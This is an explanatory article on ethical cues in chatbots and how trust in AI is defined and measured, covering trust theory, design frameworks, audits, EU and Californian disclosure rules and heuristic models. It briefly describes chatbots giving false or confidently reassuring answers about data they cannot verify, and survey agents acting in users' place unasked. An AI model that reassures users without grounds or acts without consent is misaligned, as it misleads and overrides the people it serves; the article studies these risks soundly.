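# Ethical Cues in Conversational Agents and the Measurement of Trust in AI

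## What trust, reliance and ethical cues are

A conversational agent is a program that interacts with people in natural language, by text or by voice. Text-based agents are usually called chatbots. Most current chatbots run on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text to generate language. Designers often give conversational agents ethical cues, which are features that signal a moral quality such as honesty, fairness, respect for privacy or accountability. Examples include a privacy notice, a link to a source, an admission of uncertainty and a line telling users that they are talking to a machine. Research on these cues builds on several decades of work on trust in automation. Its central question is whether a cue leads people to trust an agent as much as the agent deserves, or only to trust it more.

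Suppose a city runs a chatbot for residents who claim housing benefit. A woman asks when she must send proof of her income. The chatbot answers that she has 30 days from the date on her letter, links to the municipal rule that sets the deadline, and adds that the city will not store her question. She feels reassured and puts the letter aside for three weeks.

Some of the chatbot's qualities don't depend on what she thinks of it, such as whether the deadline it gives is right, whether its link leads to the rule in force, and whether the server deletes her question. Its actual trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would justify trusting it, while its perceived trustworthiness consists of the qualities she believes it has. Her reassurance is trust, and her decision to wait three weeks is reliance, which means acting on a system's output. If an engineer switched on logging, the system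 would become less trustworthy, but her beliefs, trust and reliance would not change. She forms her beliefs from trustworthiness cues, which are any information in the system that she uses to judge it. Ethical cues are one kind of trustworthiness cue, and the city's logo is an example of another.

### Trust as an attitude

Much of this research uses the definition of trust in *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review written with autopilots and factory controllers in mind. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". A person needs to trust an agent only when both conditions hold. A resident doesn't need to trust a chatbot about a deadline if she has the date printed in front of her, or if she would lose nothing by being late.

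Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, whereas other writers had defined it as an intention or an act. In the sequence Lee and See take from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator's decision to switch on an automatic controller depends on trust, but also on workload and on confidence in their own skill. A researcher who calls the decision itself "trust" will mix these influences together.

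*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person who trusts, whether or not that person can monitor it. The paper distinguishes trust from predictability with the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news. Employees can predict how this boss will react, so they will not take the risk of speaking up.

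Mayer and colleagues' most influential contribution is their account of why one party finds another trustworthy, which rests on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives a party influence in some domain, and it does not automatically carry over to other domains. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the perception that the party adheres to principles the trustor finds acceptable. Mayer and colleagues argue that the three can vary independently and that a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know how the company works can still damage a protégé's career.

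Lee and See match these grounds to three kinds of information about automation, which they call performance, process and purpose.

| Ground of trust between people | Counterpart in automation | What the resident would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: what the system does and how reliably | Does the chatbot usually get deadlines right? |
| Integrity | Process: how the system works and whether that suits the task | Does it draw on the current rules and handle data as stated? |
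| Benevolence | Purpose: why the designers built it | Did the city build it to help claimants, or to reduce claims? |

Benevolence is hard to apply to a program, because a program has no intentions toward anyone. Lee and See argue that automation embodies its designers' intentions, since they build it for a purpose. They add that people may attribute motives to the machine itself as it takes on human characteristics such as speech. Chatbots have far more of these characteristics than the autopilots of 2004 did.

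### From belief to behaviour

Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe a chain in which actual trustworthiness contributes to perceived trustworthiness, which leads to an attitude of trust, which can lead to trusting behaviour. They stress that this is "far from a rule", and the links can fail for different reasons.

How closely people's beliefs about a system match what it is like depends on how people form impressions. Everett and colleagues argue that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust. People judge character quickly and from little information, and irrelevant features such as attractiveness can mislead them. Interpretability is clearly relevant to trustworthiness, but the evidence is mixed on whether making a system's inner workings easier to interpret increases trust. In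 the benefits case, the woman can open the link and compare the rule with the answer. She has no similar way to inspect the server, so her belief about privacy rests almost entirely on the notice.

A person's beliefs about a chatbot also do not fully determine their attitude toward it. People differ in what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust, a stable general willingness to trust others, which matters most before they have any information about a particular party. Two residents who rate the chatbot as equally competent and honest may therefore trust it to different degrees.

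Mayer and colleagues propose that a person acts on trust only if it exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. The same resident may trust the chatbot enough to ask about a deadline but not enough to mention undeclared income. Residents may also use the chatbot without trusting it, for example if the city has closed its service counter and they have no alternative.

Studies have found mismatches between trust and reliance in both directions. Everett and colleagues cite research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements roughly equally after advice from either. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1994 experiment in which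 information about an expert system brought users' confidence closer to the system's real reliability but barely changed their willingness to take its advice. An ethical cue could likewise improve people's beliefs about a system without changing their behaviour.

Behaviour alone is weak evidence of trust. In *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, Irlenbusch (2026) writes that people may disclose personal data because they have confidence in an institution, but also because they are inattentive, under competitive pressure or reassured by an interface that appears to give them control.

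According to Mayer and colleagues, people also revise their view of another party's ability, benevolence and integrity after taking a risk and seeing how it turns out. This makes misplaced trust easier to correct for some of the chatbot's claims than for others. The resident learns that the deadline was wrong when the city rejects her late documents. But if the city keeps her question despite the privacy notice, she may never find out, and she can go on wrongly trusting the notice indefinitely.

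### Performance trust and moral trust

The deadline and the privacy notice involve different kinds of trust. Performance trust is trust that a system is capable and reliable, while moral trust is trust that it is ethical and sincere. Everett and colleagues adopt this division from earlier work on trust in robots, and they note that a system can be highly capable but deceptive, or ethically sound but unreliable. They think sincerity has become more important with LLM products, which have a reputation for "lying" because they produce false statements.

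Users of conversational agents made a similar distinction before LLMs were common. Edwards and Sanoubari (2019), in *A Need for Trust in Conversational Interface Research*, found two meanings of trust in earlier user studies. Some users of voice assistants worried about intent, particularly what data the assistant collected and what happened to it. Others talked about whether the assistant was competent.

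How much performance and morality matter for trust depends on the system. Everett and colleagues report a meta-analysis in which performance predicted trust in five categories of AI, but less strongly for social robots and chatbots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. They also describe a preprint covering 20 AI systems, in which performance was the stronger indicator of trust for systems such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger indicator for systems such as autonomous killer drones. These results make it plausible that moral signals matter for trust in chatbots, though neither concerns ethical cues directly.

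Ethical cues are meant mainly to inform moral trust because they signal moral qualities. The notice about not storing questions is no evidence that the chatbot gets the benefit rules right. If it makes the resident more confident in the deadline, a moral signal has raised her performance trust without any evidence about performance. Some cues inform both kinds of trust. A link to the rule signals openness and lets her check the answer. An admission of uncertainty signals honesty and, if accurate, shows her which answers to verify. Designers who turn a principle such as transparency into a feature therefore have to decide which kind of trust it should inform.

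### When trust is appropriate

The older literature on automation began with accidents. Lee and See recount how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They contrast this with paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. With advice, the corresponding errors are over-reliance, which means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. For example, a resident over-relies if she follows a wrong date and loses a month's benefit, and under-relies if she disbelieves a correct date and takes a morning off work to ask at the counter. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, as she would if she used the correct date but ignored an answer that contradicted the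 linked rule.

Irlenbusch broadens the definition of over-reliance to include disclosing information to a system despite evidence that the data risk is excessive. This form of over-reliance is the most relevant to privacy cues. He also warns against treating every refusal to use AI as an error, since some people avoid it on principle, out of concern for agency or dignity.

These terms describe behaviour. For the attitude behind it, researchers speak of appropriate trust, although Mehrotra and colleagues found no single agreed definition. Lee and See break it down into aspects that can fail separately:

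- Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how trustworthy it is. A resident who trusts the chatbot completely, when one in five of its deadlines is wrong, is poorly calibrated.
- Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A resident who trusts a chatbot that is right 95% of the time barely more than one that is right 60% of the time has poor resolution.
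- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A resident shows functional specificity if she trusts the chatbot on deadlines but not on calculating her payment, and temporal specificity if she trusts it less in the week after the rules change.

Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment on people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation, meaning a general tendency to trust it. When the automation's reliability was constant, they detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. One possible explanation, which Lee and See say needs further study, is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using. A cue that raises average trust could therefore make reliance better or worse, so measuring average trust alone cannot show whether the cue helps.

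Calibration is also harder to define for moral trust. Lee and See define it relative to a system's capabilities, which an error rate can measure in the case of deadlines. But for the privacy notice, the relevant fact is whether the city deletes the questions. Everett and colleagues use a broader definition that covers both cases, in which trust is calibrated when it is appropriate to how trustworthy its object is. Under this definition, even a persuasive cue is warranted only if it reflects a real quality of the system.

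### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think all of this rests on a mistake, because people can rely on machines but cannot trust them. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, makes this objection to a European Commission expert group's proposal that AI itself, and not only its makers, should be trustworthy. He compares three accounts of trust, all of which require that the person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it is competent and is vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet these conditions.

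The accounts of trust differ over motive. On the affective account, the trusted party acts out of good will toward the person. On the normative account, it acts because it has a commitment to them and ought to honour it. Betrayal is possible on both accounts. Ryan argues that AI satisfies neither, since it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility for what it does. On the rational account, trust requires only a prediction about how the other party will behave. AI fits that account, but Ryan considers a prediction that ignores motive to be merely reliance. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise argues that clinical AI systems can be reliable but cannot be trustworthy.

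The argument depends on whether trust requires good will or commitment. The philosopher Thi Nguyen's account requires neither. Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude. For example, a climber trusts a rope by relying on it without wondering whether it will hold. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2024) applies this account to chatbots and accepts that people may come to trust them in this way, but considers our relationships with AI fundamentally different from those with other machines. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, argues that reserving trust for agents also restricts our ability to distrust things that are not agents, and people may well want to say that they distrust a chatbot.

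Everett and colleagues leave open whether trust in AI is, strictly speaking, a mistake. They argue that people may treat AI as something they can trust either way, and that the evidence suggests they do. People apply social rules to computers and perceive personalities in them. In one preprint, participants found talk of trusting an AI sensible and natural, but found talk of trusting the moon or a number odd. This is compatible with the view of Ryan, who accepts that people talk this way and calls the result misplaced trust. The evidence establishes that people have an attitude researchers can ask about and whose effects on behaviour they can observe, which is enough to make measurement possible.

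The objection still applies to moral trust in particular. Ryan worries that talk of trustworthy AI diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it, and the benefits chatbot shows how that could happen. Only the city can make or break a commitment to delete a question. A resident who concludes that the chatbot is honest trusts the program, but whether that trust is justified depends on how the city runs its servers.

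## Turning ethical principles into chatbot features

A city that runs a housing benefit chatbot may have promised transparency and privacy in a policy document, but the chatbot's designers still have to decide whether to add a notice, change a database setting or hire an auditor. Most published frameworks leave this choice open, including the European Commission expert group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which Ryan criticises. The guidelines set out seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability.

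Some of these lead to a cue more directly than others. Under transparency, the group says that AI systems should not present themselves as human and that people have a right to know when they are dealing with one. A designer can do this with a line of text. Accountability includes redress for people harmed by a system. A chatbot can link to a complaints form, but redress depends on an office that reads the complaints and can correct a decision. A data centre may use a lot of electricity, but environmental well-being barely comes up in a conversation about a deadline.

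### Value-sensitive design

In value-sensitive design, designers consider human values throughout the making of a technology and consult the people it will affect. Wambsganss, Höch and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to chatbots and voice assistants in *Ethical Design of Conversational Agents*. They started from the five AI principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. These principles overlap substantially with the EU's requirements. The researchers set aside the first principle, on inclusive growth and well-being, because they saw it as encompassing the other four.

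The researchers searched the literature and, from several thousand hits, kept 87 papers with an ethical perspective on design. They grouped the problems in these papers into 15 issues, such as privacy, traceability and auditability. They then interviewed eleven people, eight of them students, for about 40 minutes each, and condensed 120 wishes into 19 "user stories". They combined the issues and stories into 14 design principles.

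Privacy is an example of how the steps connect. It falls under the OECD principle on robustness, security and safety, and it was one of the 15 issues from the literature. Interviewees wanted a commitment to data protection rules and thought regular reports would give them a good feeling about the system. Under the resulting design principle, designers should follow security standards and add an indicator that sensitive data is protected, so that users feel safe from harm or abuse.

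Seven of the 14 principles mainly change the system or how it converses, and the other seven mainly show the user a signal.

| OECD theme | Changes to the system or conversation | Signals to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred values and fairness | Collect only relevant data; check training data for bias; make the agent usable across languages and ages | A chat indicator of compliance with democratic, moral and ethical values |
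| Transparency and explainability | Build in feedback cycles and traceable structures; use professional, flexible and empathetic dialogue with a way out | An indicator, such as a certificate, of compliance with laws and standards; an indicator or avatar that explains data collection |
| Robustness, security and safety | Run regular security checks and manage risks | An indicator that sensitive data is protected; official certificates |
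| Accountability | Log and track what the system does | Evidence of regular independent audits; access to internal reporting strategies and guidelines |

Wambsganss and colleagues describe the purpose of most of these principles in terms of what users will feel or perceive. For example, the indicator of democratic values is meant to enhance "perceived fairness". A designer could satisfy that principle by putting a badge on a chatbot that discriminates. The data protection principle is safer because it calls for the security standards as well as the indicator.

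Ten experts, eight of them researchers, rated each principle from 1 to 5 for relevance, usefulness and robustness. Accessibility across languages and ages scored highest, with 4.9 for relevance. Official certificates scored 3.8 and divided the experts more than any other principle. Some saw them as a way to demonstrate commitment, while others warned that they can be deceptive. Yet the same experts gave 4.5 to the indicator of legal compliance, for which the suggested example was a certificate. The scores are therefore weak evidence for ranking one cue above another.

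Logging had the lowest score for usefulness, 3.3, and one expert thought users would feel watched. The benefits chatbot would face the same conflict between logging and privacy. An auditor would need a record of the conversation to find out why the chatbot gave a wrong deadline, but the city promises in its privacy notice not to keep one.

Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2023), in *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework*, doubt that further lists of principles will help practitioners much. They cite counts of over 80 guideline documents for AI and over 300 guidelines for voice interfaces. Their alternative is a workshop toolkit of cards, canvases and information sheets, with which a development team and outside stakeholders design an agent together. In each of three activities the two groups first work separately and then combine their results:

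1. Stakeholders write scenarios that show what matters to them, while the team lists what the technology can do. The groups match the two. A claimant might describe wanting to ask about a lodger without creating a record, and the team might match this with a mode that stores nothing.
2. Stakeholders identify and rank the values behind the matched pairs, and the team turns the pairs into design requirements. Together they look for conflicts and decide which requirements to keep or change.
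3. Both groups draft flowcharts of the conversation from a library of standard patterns. They act out their versions and discuss differences in content and tone. The transcripts and flowcharts form the prototype.

The process turns a value into lines of dialogue that a developer can implement. Sadek and colleagues had planned, but not yet carried out, an evaluation in which an independent designer would write a rival script from the same brief and target users would rate how far each script embodied the intended values. These ratings would again measure perception, and the researchers acknowledge that the field has no standard measure of whether a system embodies a value.

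### Which violations people mind most

Eleven interviews cannot show which principles matter most to users. In *A principlist-based study of the ethical design and acceptability of artificial social agents*, Richards, Vythilingam and Formosa (2023) surveyed 268 people on this question between March and June 2020; 87% were psychology students. Participants read about an AI doll for a shy girl, a personal assistant for a busy professional and an AI therapist, and talked to Sam, an on-screen guide for new students. They then rated 24 situations from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Each situation upheld or breached one or more of five principles: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability.

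Participants objected most to the doll working out which careers would suit the girl, a case of gender stereotyping (mean rating 1.92). Their next strongest objections were to the doll answering for her in a chat group and the assistant starting with a privacy level its user had not chosen (both 2.41). They also disliked Sam enrolling a student in a study group unasked (2.61) and the assistant replying to personal messages by itself (2.66). They approved most of the assistant being able to explain its recommendation (5.51). Ratings were almost the same whether participants imagined the situation in society at large or with someone close to them.

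Participants objected less to deception than one might expect. When Sam pretended to remember its own student days, the mean rating was 3.93, close to neutral. In the comments, about as many participants found the memories engaging and relatable as found them fake. Participants were also near neutral on the therapist reporting a suicidal user to the authorities against his wishes (4.23), the only breach of autonomy they did not reject on average.

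These means do not rank the principles because, as Richards and colleagues note, every situation designed around autonomy was a breach and none of those designed around beneficence was. The sample was also narrow and predates LLM chatbots. Still, in four of the five worst-rated situations, the agent acted or decided in the user's place. In the privacy-level and study-group situations, it did so without asking, and many participants who commented on the study group said that the user should have the choice. Asking beforehand might have fixed this, but telling the user afterwards would not have. Permission was not always enough, though, since the professional had himself delegated his messages to the assistant.

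### From principles to wording

The table below applies six principles to the benefits chatbot, using illustrative wording. The last column gives the conditions under which each cue would be honest.

| Principle | Cue | Example wording | What must be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosure of machine status, with a source | "I'm an automated assistant. This deadline comes from the rule linked below." | No employee is writing the replies; the linked rule is in force and supports the answer |
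| Privacy | Data notice | "We delete your questions when you close this chat." | The city, its backups and any outside supplier of the model all delete them |
| Fairness | Statement of equal service | "You can ask in Polish or Turkish and get answers of the same quality." | Tests show similar error rates in each language |
| Accountability | Named owner and a route for complaints | "The Housing Office is responsible for this service. Report a mistake here." | Staff read the reports and have the power to put mistakes right |
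| Autonomy | Request for consent | "Shall I send this form, or would you like to check it first?" | The chatbot sends nothing until she answers, and checking first costs her nothing |
| Honesty about limits | Admission of uncertainty | "I'm not sure this rule covers shared flats. Please ask the office." | Answers with this warning are wrong more often than answers without it |

The resident can open the link, but she can check little else in the last column herself. Anyone can also write the sentences in the third column with almost no effort, whether or not they are true.

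A cue can become false without anyone editing it. If the city switches to a model supplier that keeps conversations for 30 days, the notice about deletion will stay on the screen but will no longer be true. Whoever signs the supplier's contract therefore needs to know what the chatbot tells users.

### Cues in the interface and the script

Designers can build a cue into four places: the interface, the scripted dialogue, the model's trained behaviour, and the institution that runs the system. The interface includes the labels, icons, buttons and settings around the conversation. Scripted dialogue, such as a greeting, is written in advance by a person, and the program displays or speaks it under fixed conditions. In both, the designer decides the exact wording and when it appears.

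The designer has less control over what else the user notices. In 2019 Feine and colleagues published a taxonomy of 48 social cues, which are features of an agent that lead people to respond to it socially. They sorted the cues into verbal (such as small talk), visual (an avatar's facial expression), auditory (the pitch of a voice) and invisible (the delay before a reply). An ethical cue also takes one of these forms, and it always appears alongside cues that have no moral content but can influence the same decisions. Dubiel, Daronnat and Leiva (2022), in *Conversational Agents Trust Calibration*, cite a study in which simple socio-emotional features, such as a human-sounding name, made people significantly more likely to share personal banking details with an agent.

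Users may also miss an interface cue. For *Listening to the Voices*, Mildner, Cooney and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 researchers, practitioners and frequent users of conversational agents. One practitioner complained that privacy information sits three or four menus deep, and one user admitted to accepting terms without reading them all. Mildner and colleagues drew five questions for designers from the interviews, including whether users can easily find information about their personal data and control its use, and whether the agent makes clear that it has human-like features.

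A spoken assistant often has no screen for a permanent label, so disclosure depends more on what it says. Some interviewees wanted agents to announce that they are machines, and one practitioner suggested a kind of watermark. Another saw no problem, arguing that people can easily tell a device from a person. That was more plausible for the assistants in use at the time than it is for current voice models.

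### Trained behaviour

An LLM chatbot composes most of what it writes, so nobody has scripted how it admits doubt or declines to guess. The companies that train the models publish descriptions of how they want them to behave, which are another source of ethical cues. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

The 29 October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Two of these bear directly on cues. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty and transparency require a model to give a true account of its knowledge, actions and doubts. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.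 In the benefits chatbot, honesty and transparency should lead to the warning about shared flats, and human agency to the question it asks before sending a form.

OpenAI has also moved away from prescribing how such sentences should sound. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the new version of the Model Spec drops most style rules. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

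Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It says Claude should be truthful and calibrated, which includes acknowledging uncertainty and conveying no more or less confidence than Claude has. It rules out even white lies. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. A bank or a city that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore gets this cue without having to write it into its own instructions.

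A model trained to admit doubt only where it is likely to be wrong would help the resident decide which answers to check. A scripted line such as "AI can make mistakes" doesn't, because it appears under every answer.

A trained disposition is less predictable than a scripted notice, whose text and trigger a tester can check directly. An LLM generates each reply piece by piece, sampling from possible continuations, and training changes how likely each one is. A model trained to admit uncertainty will do so more often, in varying words, but will sometimes fail to do so when it should. The result can depend on how the user phrases the question, what came earlier in the conversation and what instructions the business has added. Developers can estimate how often the cue appears by running many test conversations, but publishing a principle doesn't guarantee that the cue will appear in any given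 conversation.

The companies acknowledge that their models may not fully follow their documents. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters, OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and that it is exploring new training methods. Anthropic likewise warns in its constitution that training is imperfect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar in practice to the old one. He objects that many of its new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. Guidance on difficult cases matters for ethical cues because an admission of uncertainty is most useful when the right answer is not obvious.

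Some cues should be scripted rather than learned in training. If the resident asks whether the city stores her questions, a model without access to the server settings may still give a confident, reassuring reply. Only the city knows the answer, so it should write the reply itself.

### Audits, certificates and ratings

The fourth place is the institution. Several people Wambsganss and colleagues interviewed wanted independent third parties to check an agent regularly. Users could learn something from such a body's rating or certificate that they cannot find out themselves.

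Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues (2020), in *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings*, designed a rating for outsiders who can neither modify a chatbot nor see its training data. Automated checkers test the chatbot for bias, abusive language, leaks of user information and overly complex language. Each issue receives a low, medium or high risk level. Users rank the issues by importance, either individually or as a group with similar priorities, and the method combines these rankings with the risk levels. In the simplest version, an issue's weight is the number of issues minus its rank, and the risk level with the largest total weight becomes the overall rating.

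In the paper's example, the user group ranks bias first, abusive language second, complexity third and leaks fourth, which gives weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The checkers find low risk for bias, medium for abusive language and complexity, and high for leaks. Low risk therefore has a total weight of 3, medium has 2 + 1 = 3, and high has 0. A cautious tie-breaking rule selects medium.

Because leaks come last in the ranking, the formula gives them no weight, and the chatbot would receive the same medium rating if it leaked no data. Srivastava and colleagues present the formula as one option among several and suggest that a less condensed result may be easier to explain. A label that listed the four levels separately would at least show the resident the high risk.

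The checkers can also make mistakes. One of the paper's sample utterances, "Hi Chip, hoe do I setup Lotus notes?", scores 0.5 out of 1 for abuse, apparently because the user mistyped "how". But the method includes a useful test for unstable behaviour. The raters repeat the procedure with different models, training data or users where these are available, and flag a chatbot whose rating changes. If a chatbot depends on trained dispositions, users may learn more from this test than from a single score.

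### Cues that lower trust

Most of the cues so far give users a reason to trust an agent more. Dubiel and colleagues argue that agents should sometimes reduce trust, especially when they buy or book things on a person's behalf. They worry that people who grow familiar with an agent's voice will become less critical of its recommendations. Each of their four suggestions comes with a sample conversation between an agent and a user called Tom:

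- **Control over the agent's features.** The agent asks Tom how much support he wants. In proactive mode it recommends a restaurant based on his earlier searches and offers to book. Tom then switches to manual control and searches a district himself. Users could also choose an openly synthetic voice.
- **Reflection and alternatives.** The agent points out that Tom is ordering fast food for the fourth time this week and asks why. It then offers to look for healthier restaurants that deliver.
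- **Ethical personalisation.** Before booking a cinema ticket, the agent warns Tom that the website reserves leather seats by default. He asks for the cheapest seat in future and is offered one for $18 instead of paying $25.
- **Scrutiny of results.** The agent displays flights on a smartwatch so that Tom can compare price and travel time. When he asks about cheaper options, it hesitates audibly and admits that it cannot search every provider.

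The last two suggestions show Tom that the service he is relying on has a costly default and an incomplete search. If he trusts the agent less afterwards, he has a good reason. The fast-food question, however, challenges his choice of dinner and gives him no information about the agent's reliability. Dubiel and colleagues concede that users may find the question confrontational.

The audible hesitation is also doubtful as a cue. People hesitate when they are unsure, but here a designer inserts the pause. It would mislead users unless the agent's search was incomplete. The admission about providers would work just as well without it.

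Dubiel and colleagues offer these ideas to encourage discussion and did not test them. They also do not explain how an agent would know that a particular user trusts it too much, though the cues are meant only for such users.

### What the law requires

Designers can choose whether to adopt most of these cues, but Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to a machine. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026 and covers systems that interact directly with people. Disclosure must come no later than the first interaction. The only exceptions are cases where the fact is obvious to a reasonably observant person and certain law enforcement uses.

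The disclosure duty does not depend on how risky the system is. Houthoff's *AI Act* gives a customer service chatbot as an example of a system the duty covers. The EU had amended the Act only days before the duty took effect. According to Net Influencer, the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit, to December 2027 or August 2028. It did not change the disclosure rule for chatbots.

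Article 50 contains three other duties. Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. Organisations that use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it, and those that publish deepfakes or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest must disclose the content's origin. Kingsley Napley's *The EU AI Act’s transparency rules are now live* (2026) notes one grace period, which gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That deadline has also passed. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of turnover, and adds that following an appropriate code of practice can help a company show that it complies.

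California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs by sustaining a human-like relationship, but excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide, including referrals to crisis services, and publish its details on their websites.

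The benefits chatbot would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one. Neither law requires it to link to a source or indicate uncertainty about a deadline. EU data protection law separately requires the city to tell residents how it uses their personal data, though the city may do this in a privacy policy outside the chat.

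## Why a cue changes trust, and when that trust is deserved

European law requires the city to disclose that its benefits chatbot is a machine. Theories from psychology and communication address what residents will conclude from that disclosure. They predict which cues will change trust, for whom and in which direction. They are weaker evidence than an experiment because they do not measure the size of the change or establish that it happens with a particular chatbot, but they help to work out when a rise in trust would be deserved.

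### Careful reading and rules of thumb

Most of these theories start from dual-process models, which psychologists developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion. In systematic processing, a person weighs the content of a message. In heuristic processing, a cue triggers a rule of thumb stored in memory, and the person applies it. *The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) gives the example of a reader who glances at a long message. Its length can trigger the rule that length implies strength, and the reader then judges the message strong without considering its content.

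The resident processes systematically if she opens the linked rule and compares it with the chatbot's answer, and heuristically if the mere presence of a link satisfies her. Liao and Sundar (2022) point out in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* that people tend to fall back on heuristics when they lack the motivation or the ability to examine the content. A claimant in a hurry lacks the motivation. Even a motivated claimant lacks the ability to check the privacy notice, because she cannot inspect the server.

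According to Sundar, people use a heuristic, or rule of thumb, if the cue is on their mind when they make the judgement, if the rule comes easily to them because they use it often, and if it fits the situation. People can apply a heuristic deliberately, for example by reasoning that a municipal web address is harder to fake than a logo. More often they apply it without noticing and can report only that a message feels credible. This limits what researchers can learn by asking people why they trust a system.

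Sundar applied these ideas to websites and other digital media. His MAIN model is named after four affordances, or actions that a technology makes possible: modality (text, sound or video), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. An affordance carries a cue, the cue triggers a heuristic, and the heuristic produces a judgement of quality and credibility. For example, a visitor to an online shop sees that it offers live chat with an employee. The visitor associates the chat with good service and infers that the shop's information is good too, although the chat is no evidence of that.

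Two of the model's heuristics matter especially for conversational agents. The machine heuristic is the assumption that machines are objective. Sundar describes an experiment in which people rated identical news stories higher in quality when they believed a computer, rather than news editors, had selected them. The social presence heuristic leads people to treat a system with a human-like voice or personality as a social partner. Sundar expects this heuristic to help more with emotional content, and gives the example of Ramona, an early chatbot that was very successful at getting new users to disclose things about themselves. On this account, telling a resident that the benefits chatbot is a machine could make her trust the deadlines it gives more but feel less comfortable discussing her debts with it.

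The model's flexibility is also its main weakness. A new feature can trigger a "coolness" heuristic that raises credibility or a "bells-and-whistles" heuristic that lowers it. Liao and Sundar count 29 heuristics in the model. Unless researchers specify in advance which heuristic a cue will trigger, they can use the model to explain a rise or a fall in trust equally well.

### An audit badge, from server to judgement

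Liao and Sundar extended this approach to AI in a model called MATCH. It starts with the AI model's qualities, which they group into ability, benevolent intention and integrity of process, much as Lee and See did for automation. The system has three affordances that carry cues about these qualities: the content it generates, transparency and interaction. Users process the cues systematically or heuristically to reach a judgement. In MATCH, transparency gives users something to judge but does not by itself make a system trustworthy.

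An audit badge on the benefits chatbot would pass through these stages:

1. **Quality.** The chatbot deletes residents' questions when they close the chat.
2. **Affordance.** An outside auditor inspects the servers, and the city publishes the result. This is a form of transparency.
3. **Cue.** A badge with the words "Independently audited" appears beside the text box.
4. **Heuristic.** The badge triggers the authority heuristic, the rule that one can rely on what an official or expert body has approved.
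5. **Judgement.** The resident concludes that the chatbot is safe and asks it about her undeclared lodger.

The badge does not show what the auditor inspected or when, so the resident may take it as approval of the deadlines too, which nobody audited. If she processed the cue systematically, she would open the audit report and might find that the inspection was done before the city changed its model supplier.

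The same cue can also affect users differently. Liao and Sundar illustrate this with a hypothetical symptom checker used by a patient, Eric, and his doctor, Jessie. The app shows which symptoms led to its diagnosis. Jessie can compare this explanation with her medical knowledge, but Eric lacks that knowledge and may assume the app is capable just because it provides an explanation. The explanation would then help Jessie judge how much to trust the app, but inflate Eric's trust. Liao and Sundar consider a feature that displays doctors' ratings of the app's diagnoses more promising for Eric.

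Liao and Sundar's treatment of certificates is less convincing. The symptom checker carries a certificate from the company's own internal review board, and they consider the authority heuristic well founded in this case. They do not explain what would stop such a board from approving a poor product. They estimated how well each cue would work without involving any users, and they recommend that designers test these estimates.

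### Conditions for a warranted cue

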